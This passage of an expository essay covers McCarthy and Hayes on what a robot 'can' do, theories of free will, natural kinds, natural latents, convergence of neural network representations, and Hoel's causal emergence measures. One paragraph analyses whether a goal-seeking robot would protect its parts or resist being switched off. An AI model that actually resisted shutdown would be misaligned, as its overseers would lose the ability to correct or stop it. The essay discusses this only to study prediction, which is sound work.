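Left alone, automaton 2 goes from state 0 to 2, then to 3, 4 and so on, skipping state 1. Automaton 1 could put it in state 1 by sending a 1 at the start, but it sends a 2 instead. Automaton 3 can't put it in state 1 with any signal, because the 2 from automaton 1 already takes the state past 1. By time 1, automaton 1 can no longer do it either.

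McCarthy (2000) summed up this situation with the phrase "I can, but I won't," which he credited to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. The system has no randomness or hidden details. Automaton 1 "can" do something it won't do only because the question of what it can do ignores how its own state determines its signal. On this definition, what something can do depends on its place in the system, not on its internal structure.

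McCarthy and Hayes thought that, to a first approximation, a robot should use this notion when deciding what to do. The robot's reasoning determines its action, so to consider only the action it was going to take, it would have to know its decision before making it. The same notion lets it learn from mistakes. After dropping a glass, it can consider what would have happened if it had sent a different signal to its hand, and change its procedure accordingly.

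### Where to make the cut

A person has no single set of output lines, so what he can do depends on what we count as his outputs. If we count joint movements, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of them would carry him over it. If we count the nerve signals that reach his muscles, he can't, because his muscles limit how he can move. But he can still ride a unicycle under this second choice, even if he has never learned, since the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

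McCarthy and Hayes got closest to the everyday use of "can" by imagining an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge and tries to carry them out. If we separate the will from the rest of the brain in this way, a man can't dial the President's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it, though he could dial the same digits if somebody read them out to him. Even this separation doesn't explain why someone says, "I cannot go without saying goodbye", when the obstacle is a child's feelings. If we kept narrowing the notion of "can", a person would eventually be able to do only what he actually does, and the notion would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that each of the intermediate notions is useful in some circumstances.

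How an engineer has a robot represent its own abilities has practical consequences. A robot that draws the boundary between itself and its environment at its joints may conclude that it can lift the refrigerator, and burn out a motor trying. If it ignores the fact that it doesn't know the combination, it may conclude that it can open any combination safe, since some sequence of turns would open it.

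When signals come in from outside, we can either require one fixed sequence of outputs that works whatever signals arrive, or let the outputs depend on the signals. A robot that listens can easily write down a number somebody reads out, but no fixed sequence of hand movements would work for every number. McCarthy thought both versions would be useful.

### A deterministic machine that chooses

*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) describes a two-stage process by which a machine could choose among its options. The machine first lists its possible actions and works out their consequences, then picks the action whose consequences it prefers.

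The first stage uses a branching theory. The expression Result(a, s) stands for the situation that would follow if the machine did action a in situation s. The theory gives a result for each action but doesn't specify which action the machine will take. The second stage settles that with a rule:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the machine prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to have more money. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million, so we can deduce that he will take the first. The complete theory is deterministic, but John uses a nondeterministic theory to reach his decision. McCarthy suggested that the sensation of free will is the state a machine is in after it has worked out its choices and before it picks one.

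Result(a, s) can't be a complete state of a deterministic world. If s included every particle in John's brain, the laws would lead only to the first action, and no lawful state could result from the second. McCarthy therefore said that the results an agent computes are *approximate situations*, which belong to some theoretical space the agent uses to make decisions. He thought working out what these entities should be was part of the problem of building human-level AI.

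McCarthy and Hayes described a partly undefined situation in 1969, although they officially defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. In their example, somebody offers Mr Smith $250 for his car. He isn't going to sell at that price, so the situation in which he sells is hypothetical, and much about it is undefined, including his mood and how quickly he would return to his office. But he knows enough about it to refuse the offer, and a description of every molecule would add nothing he needs.

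According to McCarthy, whether a machine chooses by comparing consequences depends on its internal structure, because another machine could behave identically without making the comparison. Most tic-tac-toe programs consider their possible moves, but a program could play exactly the same game by looking up each position in a table. Ken Thompson built chess programs that used such tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. By McCarthy's definition, programs that consider their possible moves have a simple kind of free will that programs using only tables lack.

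Suppose two game-playing programs make the same moves, but one looks ahead and scores positions while the other looks up each move in a table. This difference matters to someone who wants to change a program's behaviour, but not to an opponent who only wants to predict its next move. A programmer can make the look-ahead program lose on purpose by reversing the way it scores positions, but has to replace the table's entries one by one to get the same result. The description "it chooses the move with the best consequences" is therefore equally useful for predicting both programs, but more useful for controlling the first.

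McCarthy proposed a test for apes along these lines. The ape moves a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles, each with two settings, and ends up with either the ape or a rival. There are 64 possible arrangements. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces. Success would show that the ape hadn't simply memorised the arrangements, though it wouldn't completely rule out that the ape was using some short rule for pushing the lever instead of following the bounces in its mind.

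### Two Martians watch a meeting

This assumes that somebody has already divided the world into units with output lines. McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching people in a room. One Martian treats each person as a unit. The other puts all the heads into one unit and all the bodies into another. The second Martian can ask what the heads could achieve together. But none of its units corresponds to a single person, so it has no line to cut to find out whether one person could leave while the others stayed.

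The first Martian can argue that a person's head interacts more closely with her own body than with other people's heads. When the meeting ends, the heads will stop affecting each other, but each will go on interacting with its body.

McCarthy and Hayes used a counting argument to show that dividing a system into parts is more than a matter of taste. Suppose we write each state of a system in a cell of a grid. The row gives the state of one part and the column gives the state of the other, so every way of filling in the grid divides the system into two parts. The parts are loosely coupled if each needs to send the other only a few different signals.

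They said the result was not worth working out in detail, but a small example illustrates it. The example is a system with 100 states and a ten-by-ten grid, in which each part can send the other only a 0 or a 1.

1. Each of the 100 states can lead to any of the 100, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible systems.
2. A part needs a next state for each combination of its ten states and the two signals it can receive, which gives 10²⁰ possible rules. It also needs a signal to send from each state, which gives 2¹⁰ possibilities. For both parts together, this makes about 10⁴⁶ combinations.
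3. There are 100! ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to fill in the grid. If we ignore differences that come only from reordering the rows and columns or swapping the two parts, about 3.5 × 10¹⁴⁴ are left.
4. Multiplying these gives at most about 4 × 10¹⁹⁰ loosely coupled systems.

Fewer than one in a billion possible systems can therefore be divided this way. McCarthy and Hayes inferred that a system with one loosely coupled division would very rarely have a second, apart from trivial renamings. They concluded that our division of the world into people and things almost certainly has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status".

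The count is right, but the inference from it to the real world is weak because it wrongly assumes that all possible systems are equally likely. Coarse laws are far more common among the elementary cellular automata, which apply one local rule everywhere, than among random automata. Something similar may well be true of loosely coupled divisions.

A system that has one such division may be especially likely to have others. Two people in a room make four loosely coupled units, two heads and two bodies, which we can sort into pairs in three ways. The second Martian's division is one of these, and it is looser than almost any division of a random automaton, since nerves carry far less than the full state of the brain. So we can't use the counting argument to choose between the Martians, and the first Martian has to rely on comparing how strong the interactions are.

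McCarthy and Hayes mentioned a stronger rival, a creature that divides matter into overlapping waves (its Fourier components) instead of objects in places. For some systems this division works better. In a row of equal weights joined by ideal springs, every weight pushes its neighbours, but each wave pattern evolves independently of the others. The method would work badly for the meeting, because one person crossing the room would change nearly all the waves.

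How strongly two parts interact is an objective fact, so one division can be objectively better than another, but this doesn't show that there is only one best division. That may not matter much to the engineer, who already knows which wires the robot's program controls and can divide the system there. The robot still needs to divide up the rest of the kitchen, and it has a good reason to treat the glass and the table as separate units, because it can move one without moving the other.

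### Options that exist only at the agent's level

McCarthy gets options out of a deterministic system by ignoring how an agent's own state determines its output. List gets them by coarse-graining, and holds that several actions can be open to a person even if physics is deterministic. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), List argues that we can't explain human behaviour without treating people as agents. Explaining someone's behaviour this way, he argues, requires assuming that she had alternatives, and these are possible given her state as psychology describes it.

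Gebharter's (2020) model in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* shows both how this works and what critics dislike about it. The model has three possible physical histories, each deterministic. Here they are with labels from the case of the thirsty woman.

| Physical history | Probability | Her state before the choice | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Not thirsty | Doesn't drink |
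| B | 0.3 | Thirsty | Doesn't drink |
| C | 0.5 | Thirsty | Drinks |

If we know only that she is thirsty, the probability that she drinks is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the probability that she doesn't is 0.375. List would say that both actions are open to her. But Gebharter points out that in a deterministic world she is already in one particular history. If it is C, she will drink, and not drinking is not a real possibility. On this view, the probabilities reflect only someone's ignorance of her physical state, and they could explain why she feels free without showing that she is.

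List considered this reply in an interview, Scientific American's *Free Will Is Real*, where he acknowledged that some people would call higher-level indeterminism "merely 'epistemic'" and said he had arguments for treating it as a real phenomenon. He has a point, since "thirsty" is compatible with both outcomes in the model, whatever anybody knows. But Gebharter can accept that. The two disagree about which facts to hold fixed when we ask what she could have done. *No Easy Compatibilism* argues that List has to stop holding fixed either the complete physical past or the laws of nature, as older attempts to reconcile free will with determinism did, and that he gives no reason to think his version is easier to accept. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, similarly accept that List's two-level model is consistent but find it philosophically insufficient.

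Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, raises an objection that matters more to the engineer. Suppose we want to predict which ice cream Freddy will buy. We start with his options, the flavours on the van, and then use his tastes to work out which he will choose. List's possibilities, by contrast, already depend on Freddy's tastes. If psychologists discovered laws that predicted his choice exactly from his tastes and surroundings, he would have no options left in List's sense. Yet Freddy would still have to compare the flavours, and psychologists would presumably welcome the discovery.

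Knowles proposes holding the outside circumstances fixed and leaving the agent's desires, values and intentions unspecified. This is close to McCarthy and Hayes's cut at the organ of will. Freddy then has every flavour on the van as an option, however predictable he is, just as automaton 1 has its option in a system that is deterministic at the only level described. This seems better than List's approach for designing an agent. Branching at a higher level isn't even sufficient for choice, since "cold" in the toy room can have two possible successors without the room choosing between them.

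Knowles also objects to leaving out all lower-level facts. If someone has two shiny pieces of metal and only one is gold, the metals' microscopic properties affect which one he can bend with his teeth. This is a good reason to let an agent represent whatever details affect its options, though in this case the word "gold" is enough.

### When a machine counts as choosing

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies his account of free will to artificial systems. A system has free will in his sense if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, has alternative possibilities, and controls its actions, meaning that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. To decide whether it meets these conditions, we should ask whether describing it as an agent explains its behaviour better than other descriptions do. A predictable system can still have free will. List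 always orders a non-alcoholic drink, so his friends could predict his order, but he still chooses it.

List excludes thermostats. He also excludes chess computers, because we could describe one as a rule that maps each board position to the next. McCarthy includes chess programs because they compare moves. List's rule exists as a mathematical function, but nobody can write it out as a table except for small endgames. A usable version has to include how the program scores positions, and List admits in a footnote that this may not really eliminate the choice. McCarthy's criterion is more informative for a programmer who wants to change how the machine plays.

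List would attribute free will to an AI system so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining, so Dennett's Martians might never have to call anything an agent. List can answer that a good explanation is evidence of agency rather than its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. We would then still need to know what agency is, and a process that compares consequences is a good candidate.

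### A forecast of one's own choice

The robot's belief that it has options is, in one respect, also just ignorance, since McCarthy and Hayes justified it by the fact that the robot hasn't yet computed what it will do. But an observer and an agent use a list of options differently. McCarthy describes a human watching a chess program who can rule out the disastrous moves but can't tell which of two others it will play. Someone with a copy of the program could run it to find out, and would then no longer need the list of two. The program itself would still need the list, because it finds a good move by comparing the options.

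Suppose the engineer tries to remove the robot's uncertainty about its choice by having a second computer simulate the robot and send it a forecast that it will turn left. If the engineer has built the robot to do the opposite of whatever it reads, it turns right, and no forecast it reads can be correct. If the robot obeys forecasts, either "left" or "right" would come true, and neither would help it find the tap. If it ignores the forecast and compares consequences, it still has to work out what would happen if it turned right. A forecast that the engineer keeps from the robot can be perfectly accurate, so the robot's uncertainty is not evidence that physics leaves its choice open.

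Even if a robot fetching a woman a glass of water knew the position of every particle, it would need to represent actions it doesn't take, such as a turn it decides against. It could do this without high-level terms, by supposing different signals to its motors and calculating how all the particles would then move. So the need to consider options is a reason to let an agent represent interventions, but isn't by itself a reason to give it terms like "glass" and "tap". The robot needs those terms because its camera can pick out a glass but not a molecule, and because the particle calculation would take longer than the woman is willing to wait.

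## Natural kinds and the choice of concepts for an intelligent system

A robot that can see the glass and the tap still has to decide which things to group together. There are 4,140 ways to group even the toy room's eight micro-states, and a camera image allows vastly more. If the thirsty woman asks for a slice of lemon in her water, the robot needs a concept of lemons that will work on fruit it has never seen.

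### Describing a lemon

McCarthy thought that defining a lemon for the robot, for example as a small, yellow, sour fruit, was the wrong approach because lemons are a *natural kind*, a category whose members share many properties, including some that nobody has discovered yet. He held that natural kinds are "described rather than defined". We know lemons as small yellow fruit, but that description doesn't pick out all lemons and only lemons. Geneticists could breed large blue ones, and there might be good reasons to call them lemons.

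A robot that defined lemons by size and colour would have to deny that a blue fruit was a lemon, whatever its seeds, juice and genes were like. An engineer could edit the definition, but the robot would have no basis for deciding which of its other beliefs about lemons apply to the blue fruit. If "lemon" instead means "the kind of fruit these examples belong to", the robot only believes that lemons have a certain size and colour, so it can give up those beliefs and keep the rest.

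A single kind term can also cover more than one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of jade, which is two minerals, though many people might suppose it is one. A robot therefore must be able to split a concept as well as revise its beliefs about it.

McCarthy described a child who buys a lemon by knowing just enough to tell lemons from the other fruit in that shop. This is easier because there is no continuous range of fruits between lemons and oranges, whereas hills grade into mountains and people disagree about which is which. If the shop started selling yellow limes, the child would need a new way to pick out lemons but not a new concept of them. A robot should likewise keep its tests for recognising lemons in a particular place separate from its concept of a lemon.

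### Green and grue

When we use a kind term, we expect that what is true of some members will be true of others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone can't tell us which concepts justify this expectation. Call something *grue* if it is green and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But the emeralds that miners first dig up in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

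Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject it. Suppose "grue" means green if examined before 2030 and otherwise blue, and "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen". Looking for the shortest description doesn't settle the matter either, because the length also depends on the starting words.

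An engineer has a practical reason to prefer green to grue, since a light sensor can detect green without a clock. But this doesn't show that future emeralds will be green. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks 2006) also considers the reply that grue is an unnatural property. This is surely right, but we still need to know what makes a property natural.

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*, meaning that people have used "green" in far more predictions than "grue". This is little help to a robot that hasn't made any predictions. It also counts against new scientific concepts, however good they are. McCarthy's *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) mentions positively charged particles as a category that science had to discover before anyone could generalise about it.

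In a 1969 essay, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine tied induction to similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if all three are grue. Quine thought that natural selection had given people a sense of similarity that roughly matches the regularities in nature, and that science then improves on it. For example, things of the same colour look alike but may have little else in common, and zoologists can compare animals by how recently they shared an ancestor instead of by how similar they are.

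This explains why our concepts have worked, but it doesn't fully justify relying on them, because ancestors who expected emeralds to be grue would have done just as well up to now. In a related puzzle, a green leaf seems to confirm that all ravens are black because it is neither black nor a raven. McCarthy thought AI researchers should evade this problem rather than solve it. A baby isn't troubled by it because it can't formulate "all non-black things are non-ravens", and he suggested giving robots a similarly restricted language for their hypotheses. He also thought that babies may have some kinds built in, since they find "apple" easier to learn than "yellow". An engineer could keep out "grue" in the same way, although the robot would then depend on the engineer having good prejudices.

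### What holds a kind together

John Stuart Mill observed that white things don't form a natural kind. We can infer almost nothing else about an object from its being white, but a lot from its being a lemon. The philosopher Richard Boyd explained this difference by proposing that a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Lemon trees share genes that produce sour juice, scented oil and yellow rind, so these usually occur together. No single property has to be present, so on this account a lemon could be blue.

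The mechanism can also lie partly outside the members of the kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes worms that live at hot vents on the ocean floor and have no digestive tract. They supply vent chemicals to bacteria inside their bodies, which process the chemicals for them. A worm without the features its bacteria need would die, so those features stay together.

De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, applies Boyd's account to diseases. The mechanism is whatever has gone wrong in the body, and it explains why certain symptoms, test results, responses to treatment and prognoses tend to occur together. A doctor who diagnoses diabetes in the woman who is always thirsty can therefore predict much more than her thirst. Mechanisms can also show where to divide a kind. "Diabetes" is a little like "jade" in that it covers things that differ underneath. In type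 1 diabetes the body makes almost no insulin, and in type 2 it responds poorly to insulin.

The philosopher Carl Craver doubts that the world alone determines when two mechanisms are of the same kind, or where one mechanism ends and another begins. Matthew Slater avoids this difficulty by requiring only that a kind's cluster of properties be stable enough to support predictions and explanations. That would be enough for a robot that only picks lemons from a bowl. A robot that breeds lemons also needs to know the mechanism, because it will be changing what holds the cluster together.

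John Dupré argues that there are countless overlapping ways to divide the world into kinds, and that the right one depends on our interests. One of his examples is that florists sell calla lilies as lilies, but botanists don't put them in the lily genus. Even within biology there are several defensible ways to sort organisms into species. Dupré calls his view *promiscuous realism*. He denies being a conventionalist, someone who thinks people create kinds rather than discover them, because he believes the members of his many kinds really have properties in common.

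People can be interested in a category that has no members. Ian Hacking's example is "satanic ritual abuse", which British authorities investigated in the 1990s after reports of it. An independent commission found that the evidence supported none of the charges. Paediatricians in Denver also constructed the category "child abuse", in discussions in 1961, but investigators found real cases of it. As with the coarse-grained automata, people can choose groupings according to their interests, but only from among those that work. A robot florist and a robot botanist may therefore need different concepts of a lily, but neither has any use for "grue".

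### Concepts that different minds can share

If interests differ this much, an engineer can't assume that a robot's concepts will match those of the people it serves. The AI researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many kinds of minds in the same environment will learn roughly the same high-level concepts, because the environment favours them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out its possible meanings before they hear it.

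A *latent* variable is one that we infer instead of observing directly. Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into two or more parts and call a latent variable *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the variable, the parts are independent, so one part provides no further information about another.
- **Redundancy:** we can recover the variable from any one part.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in a distant chunk.

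A smaller example uses two coins, one of which lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Somebody picks a coin at random and tosses it ten times, then ten more. Several variables could describe what happened.

| Variable | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Which coin it is | Yes | Nearly always |
| Which coin it is, and the first toss | Yes | No |
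| Every toss in the first batch | Yes | No |
| The first toss | No | No |
| That it is a coin | No | Yes |

Only the first variable comes close to meeting both conditions. The coin that favours heads gives six or more heads in all but about one batch in 600, so either batch is nearly always enough to identify the coin. Uncertainty about which coin it is starts at 1 bit and falls to an average of 0.47 bits after one toss and about 0.003 bits after ten.

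Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. If each batch of tosses reveals which coin it is, the batches share that information, and a variable that makes them independent must contain everything they share. Suppose Alice's concept is which coin it is, and Bob has another concept that fully explains why the batches resemble each other. Bob's concept may include extra details, such as the first toss, but anyone who knows its value can work out the value of Alice's.

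They also prove that Alice can be sure of this *only* if her variable is natural. Bob could use the whole first batch or the whole second batch as his "concept", since either one trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from each batch.

In their own example, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first result. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of being fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines Carol's first result to within 0.12 bits.

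Neither variable is exactly natural, though. A finite number of tosses cannot determine the precise bias. Knowing that heads were the majority both times does not make the batches independent, because 900 heads in one batch still suggests about 900 in the other rather than 600. The bias rounded to the nearest few percent would nearly meet both conditions.

Some sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the observations into the same parts, so it can't be used to choose between the two Martians, who divided a roomful of people into different units. It also can't be used to rule out "grue", since someone who expects emeralds to be grue makes different predictions from someone who expects them to be green.

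Being translatable doesn't guarantee that a mind will learn a concept, either. Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that minds often learn such concepts, on the grounds that a mind with limited capacity should tend to store the smallest variable that is sufficient.

The statistician Brian Everitt warned in 1984 against naming latent variables and then treating them as real, in a passage quoted by *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010). His example was "verbal ability", which he considered shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. If verbal ability were a natural latent, that would partly answer Everitt, because every full explanation of those correlations would have to contain it. It still might not correspond to any single thing in the brain.

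### Whether trained networks agree

Researchers can use artificial neural networks to test whether separate learners form the same concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so researchers can measure which inputs are close together. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, Huh's team found the ten pictures nearest to it in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model, then counted the matches. More capable language models had more matches with vision models.

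The agreement was never very high. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 of a neighbour by chance. The overlap fell to 0.008 when neighbours could come from 15 million items. In a small collection, a car's neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, its neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

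Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size doesn't fully explain the fall. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Richer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

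Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even if the networks have nothing in common, partly because deeper networks have more layers in which to find a good match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained by chance. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that networks converge on the overall layout.

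In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the overall layouts of two networks can agree about which items are linked without agreeing about distances. They joined all the items in each network with the shortest tree of links, and found that these trees also matched better in more capable models. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 88 percent of the matching links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the test of neighbours. They also showed that Gröger's correction can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, because it applies to the best match among all layers. It is therefore still unclear whether overall layouts converge.

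None of these scores shows which concepts networks share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues looked for them in 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 types of object. They broke each model's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions, some for categories like animals or food and others for colours or textures. They scored each of the 8,100 dimensions by how well it reappeared in other models, with 0 meaning chance and 1 a perfect match.

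The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on the same model typically gave 0.84. Untrained networks scored close to 0. People also looked at the pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. They could find no meaning in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4 percent of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 percent at least partly reflected a type of object or a concept. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of visual neurons in macaques and which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out.

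This is good evidence for a modest version of Wentworth's hypothesis, though Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". A model's less shared dimensions contributed as much to its similarities as its more shared ones. In a group of networks with the same architecture and training pictures, those that learned to recognise objects or scenes had more shared dimensions than those that learned simpler visual tasks such as removing noise. This fits Dupré's view that useful kinds depend on interests. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their models are mostly suited to tasks people find useful, so some of the agreement may come from human interests rather than the world.

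Even a single network can be described with more than one list of concepts. Researchers use tools called sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into features that people can understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two of these tools on the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values. The two shared only 30 percent of their features. An engineer who finds a "lemon" feature this way should check whether it reappears with another starting value before treating it as the model's concept of a lemon.

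*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from converging representations, and suggests studying what representations do in particular tasks. The robot's task here is to bring the right fruit. It can do this without representing lemons exactly as the woman does, as long as they agree on which fruits are lemons, including unusual ones.

### Is "agent" a natural kind?

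If "agent" is a kind like "lemon", studying some agents should teach us about others, including ones nobody has built yet. If it is more like "white thing", we can expect to learn very little about the others.

If we learn that an animal is looking for water, we can predict much of its behaviour. It will probably go round obstacles, return to places where it has found water before, and stop searching once it has drunk enough. Most of these predictions also apply to a robot fetching water. In animals, natural selection is a plausible mechanism for keeping such traits together, since it rarely favours senses that an animal can't act on. For agents in general, the mechanism might be the logic of pursuing goals. Information and working parts are useful for nearly any goal, so a system that is good at choosing actions for their consequences should often seek information and protect its parts.

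Goals also look a little like natural latents. We can often infer that the woman wants a drink either from what she says or from where she walks, and once we know this, we learn less about her route from her words.

Outside animals, however, the features in this cluster can occur separately. A chess program chooses moves for their consequences but does nothing to protect its power supply, because it evaluates only what happens on the board. McCarthy recommended understanding mind "a feature at a time", without assuming that a system with one mental quality has the others. He was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too hot or too cold, and compared this to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Systems then form a gradual series from thermostats through chess programs to dogs and people, with no gap like the one between lemons and oranges.

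Boyd's clusters can have vague boundaries, so agents could still be a natural kind without a sharp gap between them and other systems. A more serious problem is that the systems we call agents may have nothing relevant in common underneath. Evolution shaped the dog's brain and programmers wrote the chess program, so "agent" could turn out to be like "jade", which names two different minerals. McCarthy also thought that many philosophical notions, such as meaning and necessity, aren't natural kinds, and that treating them as natural kinds leads to fruitless arguments about what they really are.

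"Agent" may be closer to "alarm clock", a category based on what something does. McCarthy noted that a motel guest may not notice whether the clock by the bed is mechanical, runs off the power line or uses a quartz crystal. The guest can predict that it will ring at seven, but not whether it will keep working through a power cut. Similarly, knowing that something is an agent helps us predict how it will pursue a goal in the situations it can represent, but helps much less in predicting how it will break down or what else it will want. To predict whether a robot will resist being switched off, an engineer would do better to find out whether it can represent the switch, and whether it expects to fetch less water once somebody has pressed it. The fact that animals resist being killed isn't enough reason to assume that the robot will resist too.

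## Measuring causal strength at different scales

Scores would help an engineer choose between several sets of concepts for describing the same machine. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed such scores, beginning in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. These scores measure how strongly a system's present state determines its next one. For some systems, a coarse description scores higher than the most detailed description possible, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*. Hoel made the most ambitious claim for these scores in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), concluding that higher scales can have causal influence "above and beyond the microscale".

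### Effective information

The calculation starts from a *transition table*, which has a row for each present state of the system and a column for each possible next state. Each cell holds the probability of going from the row's state to the column's state. Hoel treats each row as the result of an intervention, so it covers what would happen if somebody put the system into that state, even if the system would never get there by itself.

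*Effective information*, or EI, summarizes the table in one number. Suppose Ann sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely, and the system takes one step. Bob sees only the resulting state. EI is the average amount, in bits, that Bob learns about which state Ann chose. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A light switch that always works has an effective information (EI) of 1 bit, because the bulb reveals whether the switch is up or down. In his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel also considers a bulb that stays dark 20 percent of the time when the switch is up. A dark bulb could then mean either position, so the EI falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 settings, each producing a different brightness, has an EI of 8 bits.

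EI depends on two properties of the table and on its size. *Determinism* is high if each state reliably leads to one next state. *Degeneracy* is high if many states lead to the same next state, since Bob then can't tell where the system started. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, and for a system with n states

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Hoel calls the difference in brackets *effectiveness*. It equals 1 only if every state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. The switch and the dial both have an effectiveness of 1, and the dial has a higher EI only because it has more states. Grouping states reduces log₂ n, so a coarse description can have a higher EI only if its effectiveness rises enough to compensate.

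### Eight states or two

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves to one of those seven at random. If it is in state 8, it stays there.

When Bob sees state 8, he knows that Ann chose state 8, which is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When he sees any other state, he can only rule out state 8, which is worth log₂(8/7), or about 0.193 bits. He sees state 8 one time in eight, so

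EI = 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.193 ≈ 0.544 bits

We can now group states 1 to 7 into a macro-state A and call state 8 B. Each always leads to itself, so if Ann chooses A or B with equal probability, Bob can always tell which she chose. The EI is therefore 1 bit, 0.456 bits higher than for the detailed description.

The gap grows with the number of random states. With 999 random states and one fixed state, the EI of the micro-description would be about 0.011 bits, while grouping the 999 together would still give 1 bit.

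The system doesn't have to be random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, describes a version in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1. Determinism is then perfect, but degeneracy is 0.82 and the EI is again 0.544 bits. Hoel's own deterministic example is a network of six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both its inputs were on. The gates have 64 joint states, but many share successors, so the EI is 2.43 bits of a possible 6. Grouping the states into eight macro-states removes the degeneracy and raises the EI to 3 bits.

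EI is zero for some useless descriptions. One coarse-graining of rule 110 has an EI of zero because every cell turns to 0 after one step, whatever the starting row. A reader on the forum of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) put a similar case to Hoel. If we lump everything in the universe into one state U, then U always leads to U, which is perfectly reliable but worthless. Since this description has only one state, its EI is log₂ 1, which is also zero. But laws under which nothing ever changes can still have a high EI. Rule 204, which leaves every cell as it is, has the highest EI possible.

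### Codes for a noisy channel

Hoel explains the gain by comparing a system to a communication channel. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the amount of information a noisy channel carries depends on how often the sender uses each input. The *channel capacity* is the most information the channel can carry under any choice of frequencies. An error-correcting code gets close to this limit by using combinations of inputs that the receiver can reliably tell apart.

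Hoel argues that a coarse description is a code of this kind. In a smaller version of his example, three states are random and one is fixed. If a sender uses all four states as separate signals, a twelve-bit message takes six steps, at two bits per step, but arrives with many errors. If the sender uses only the two groups, the message takes twelve steps and arrives without errors.

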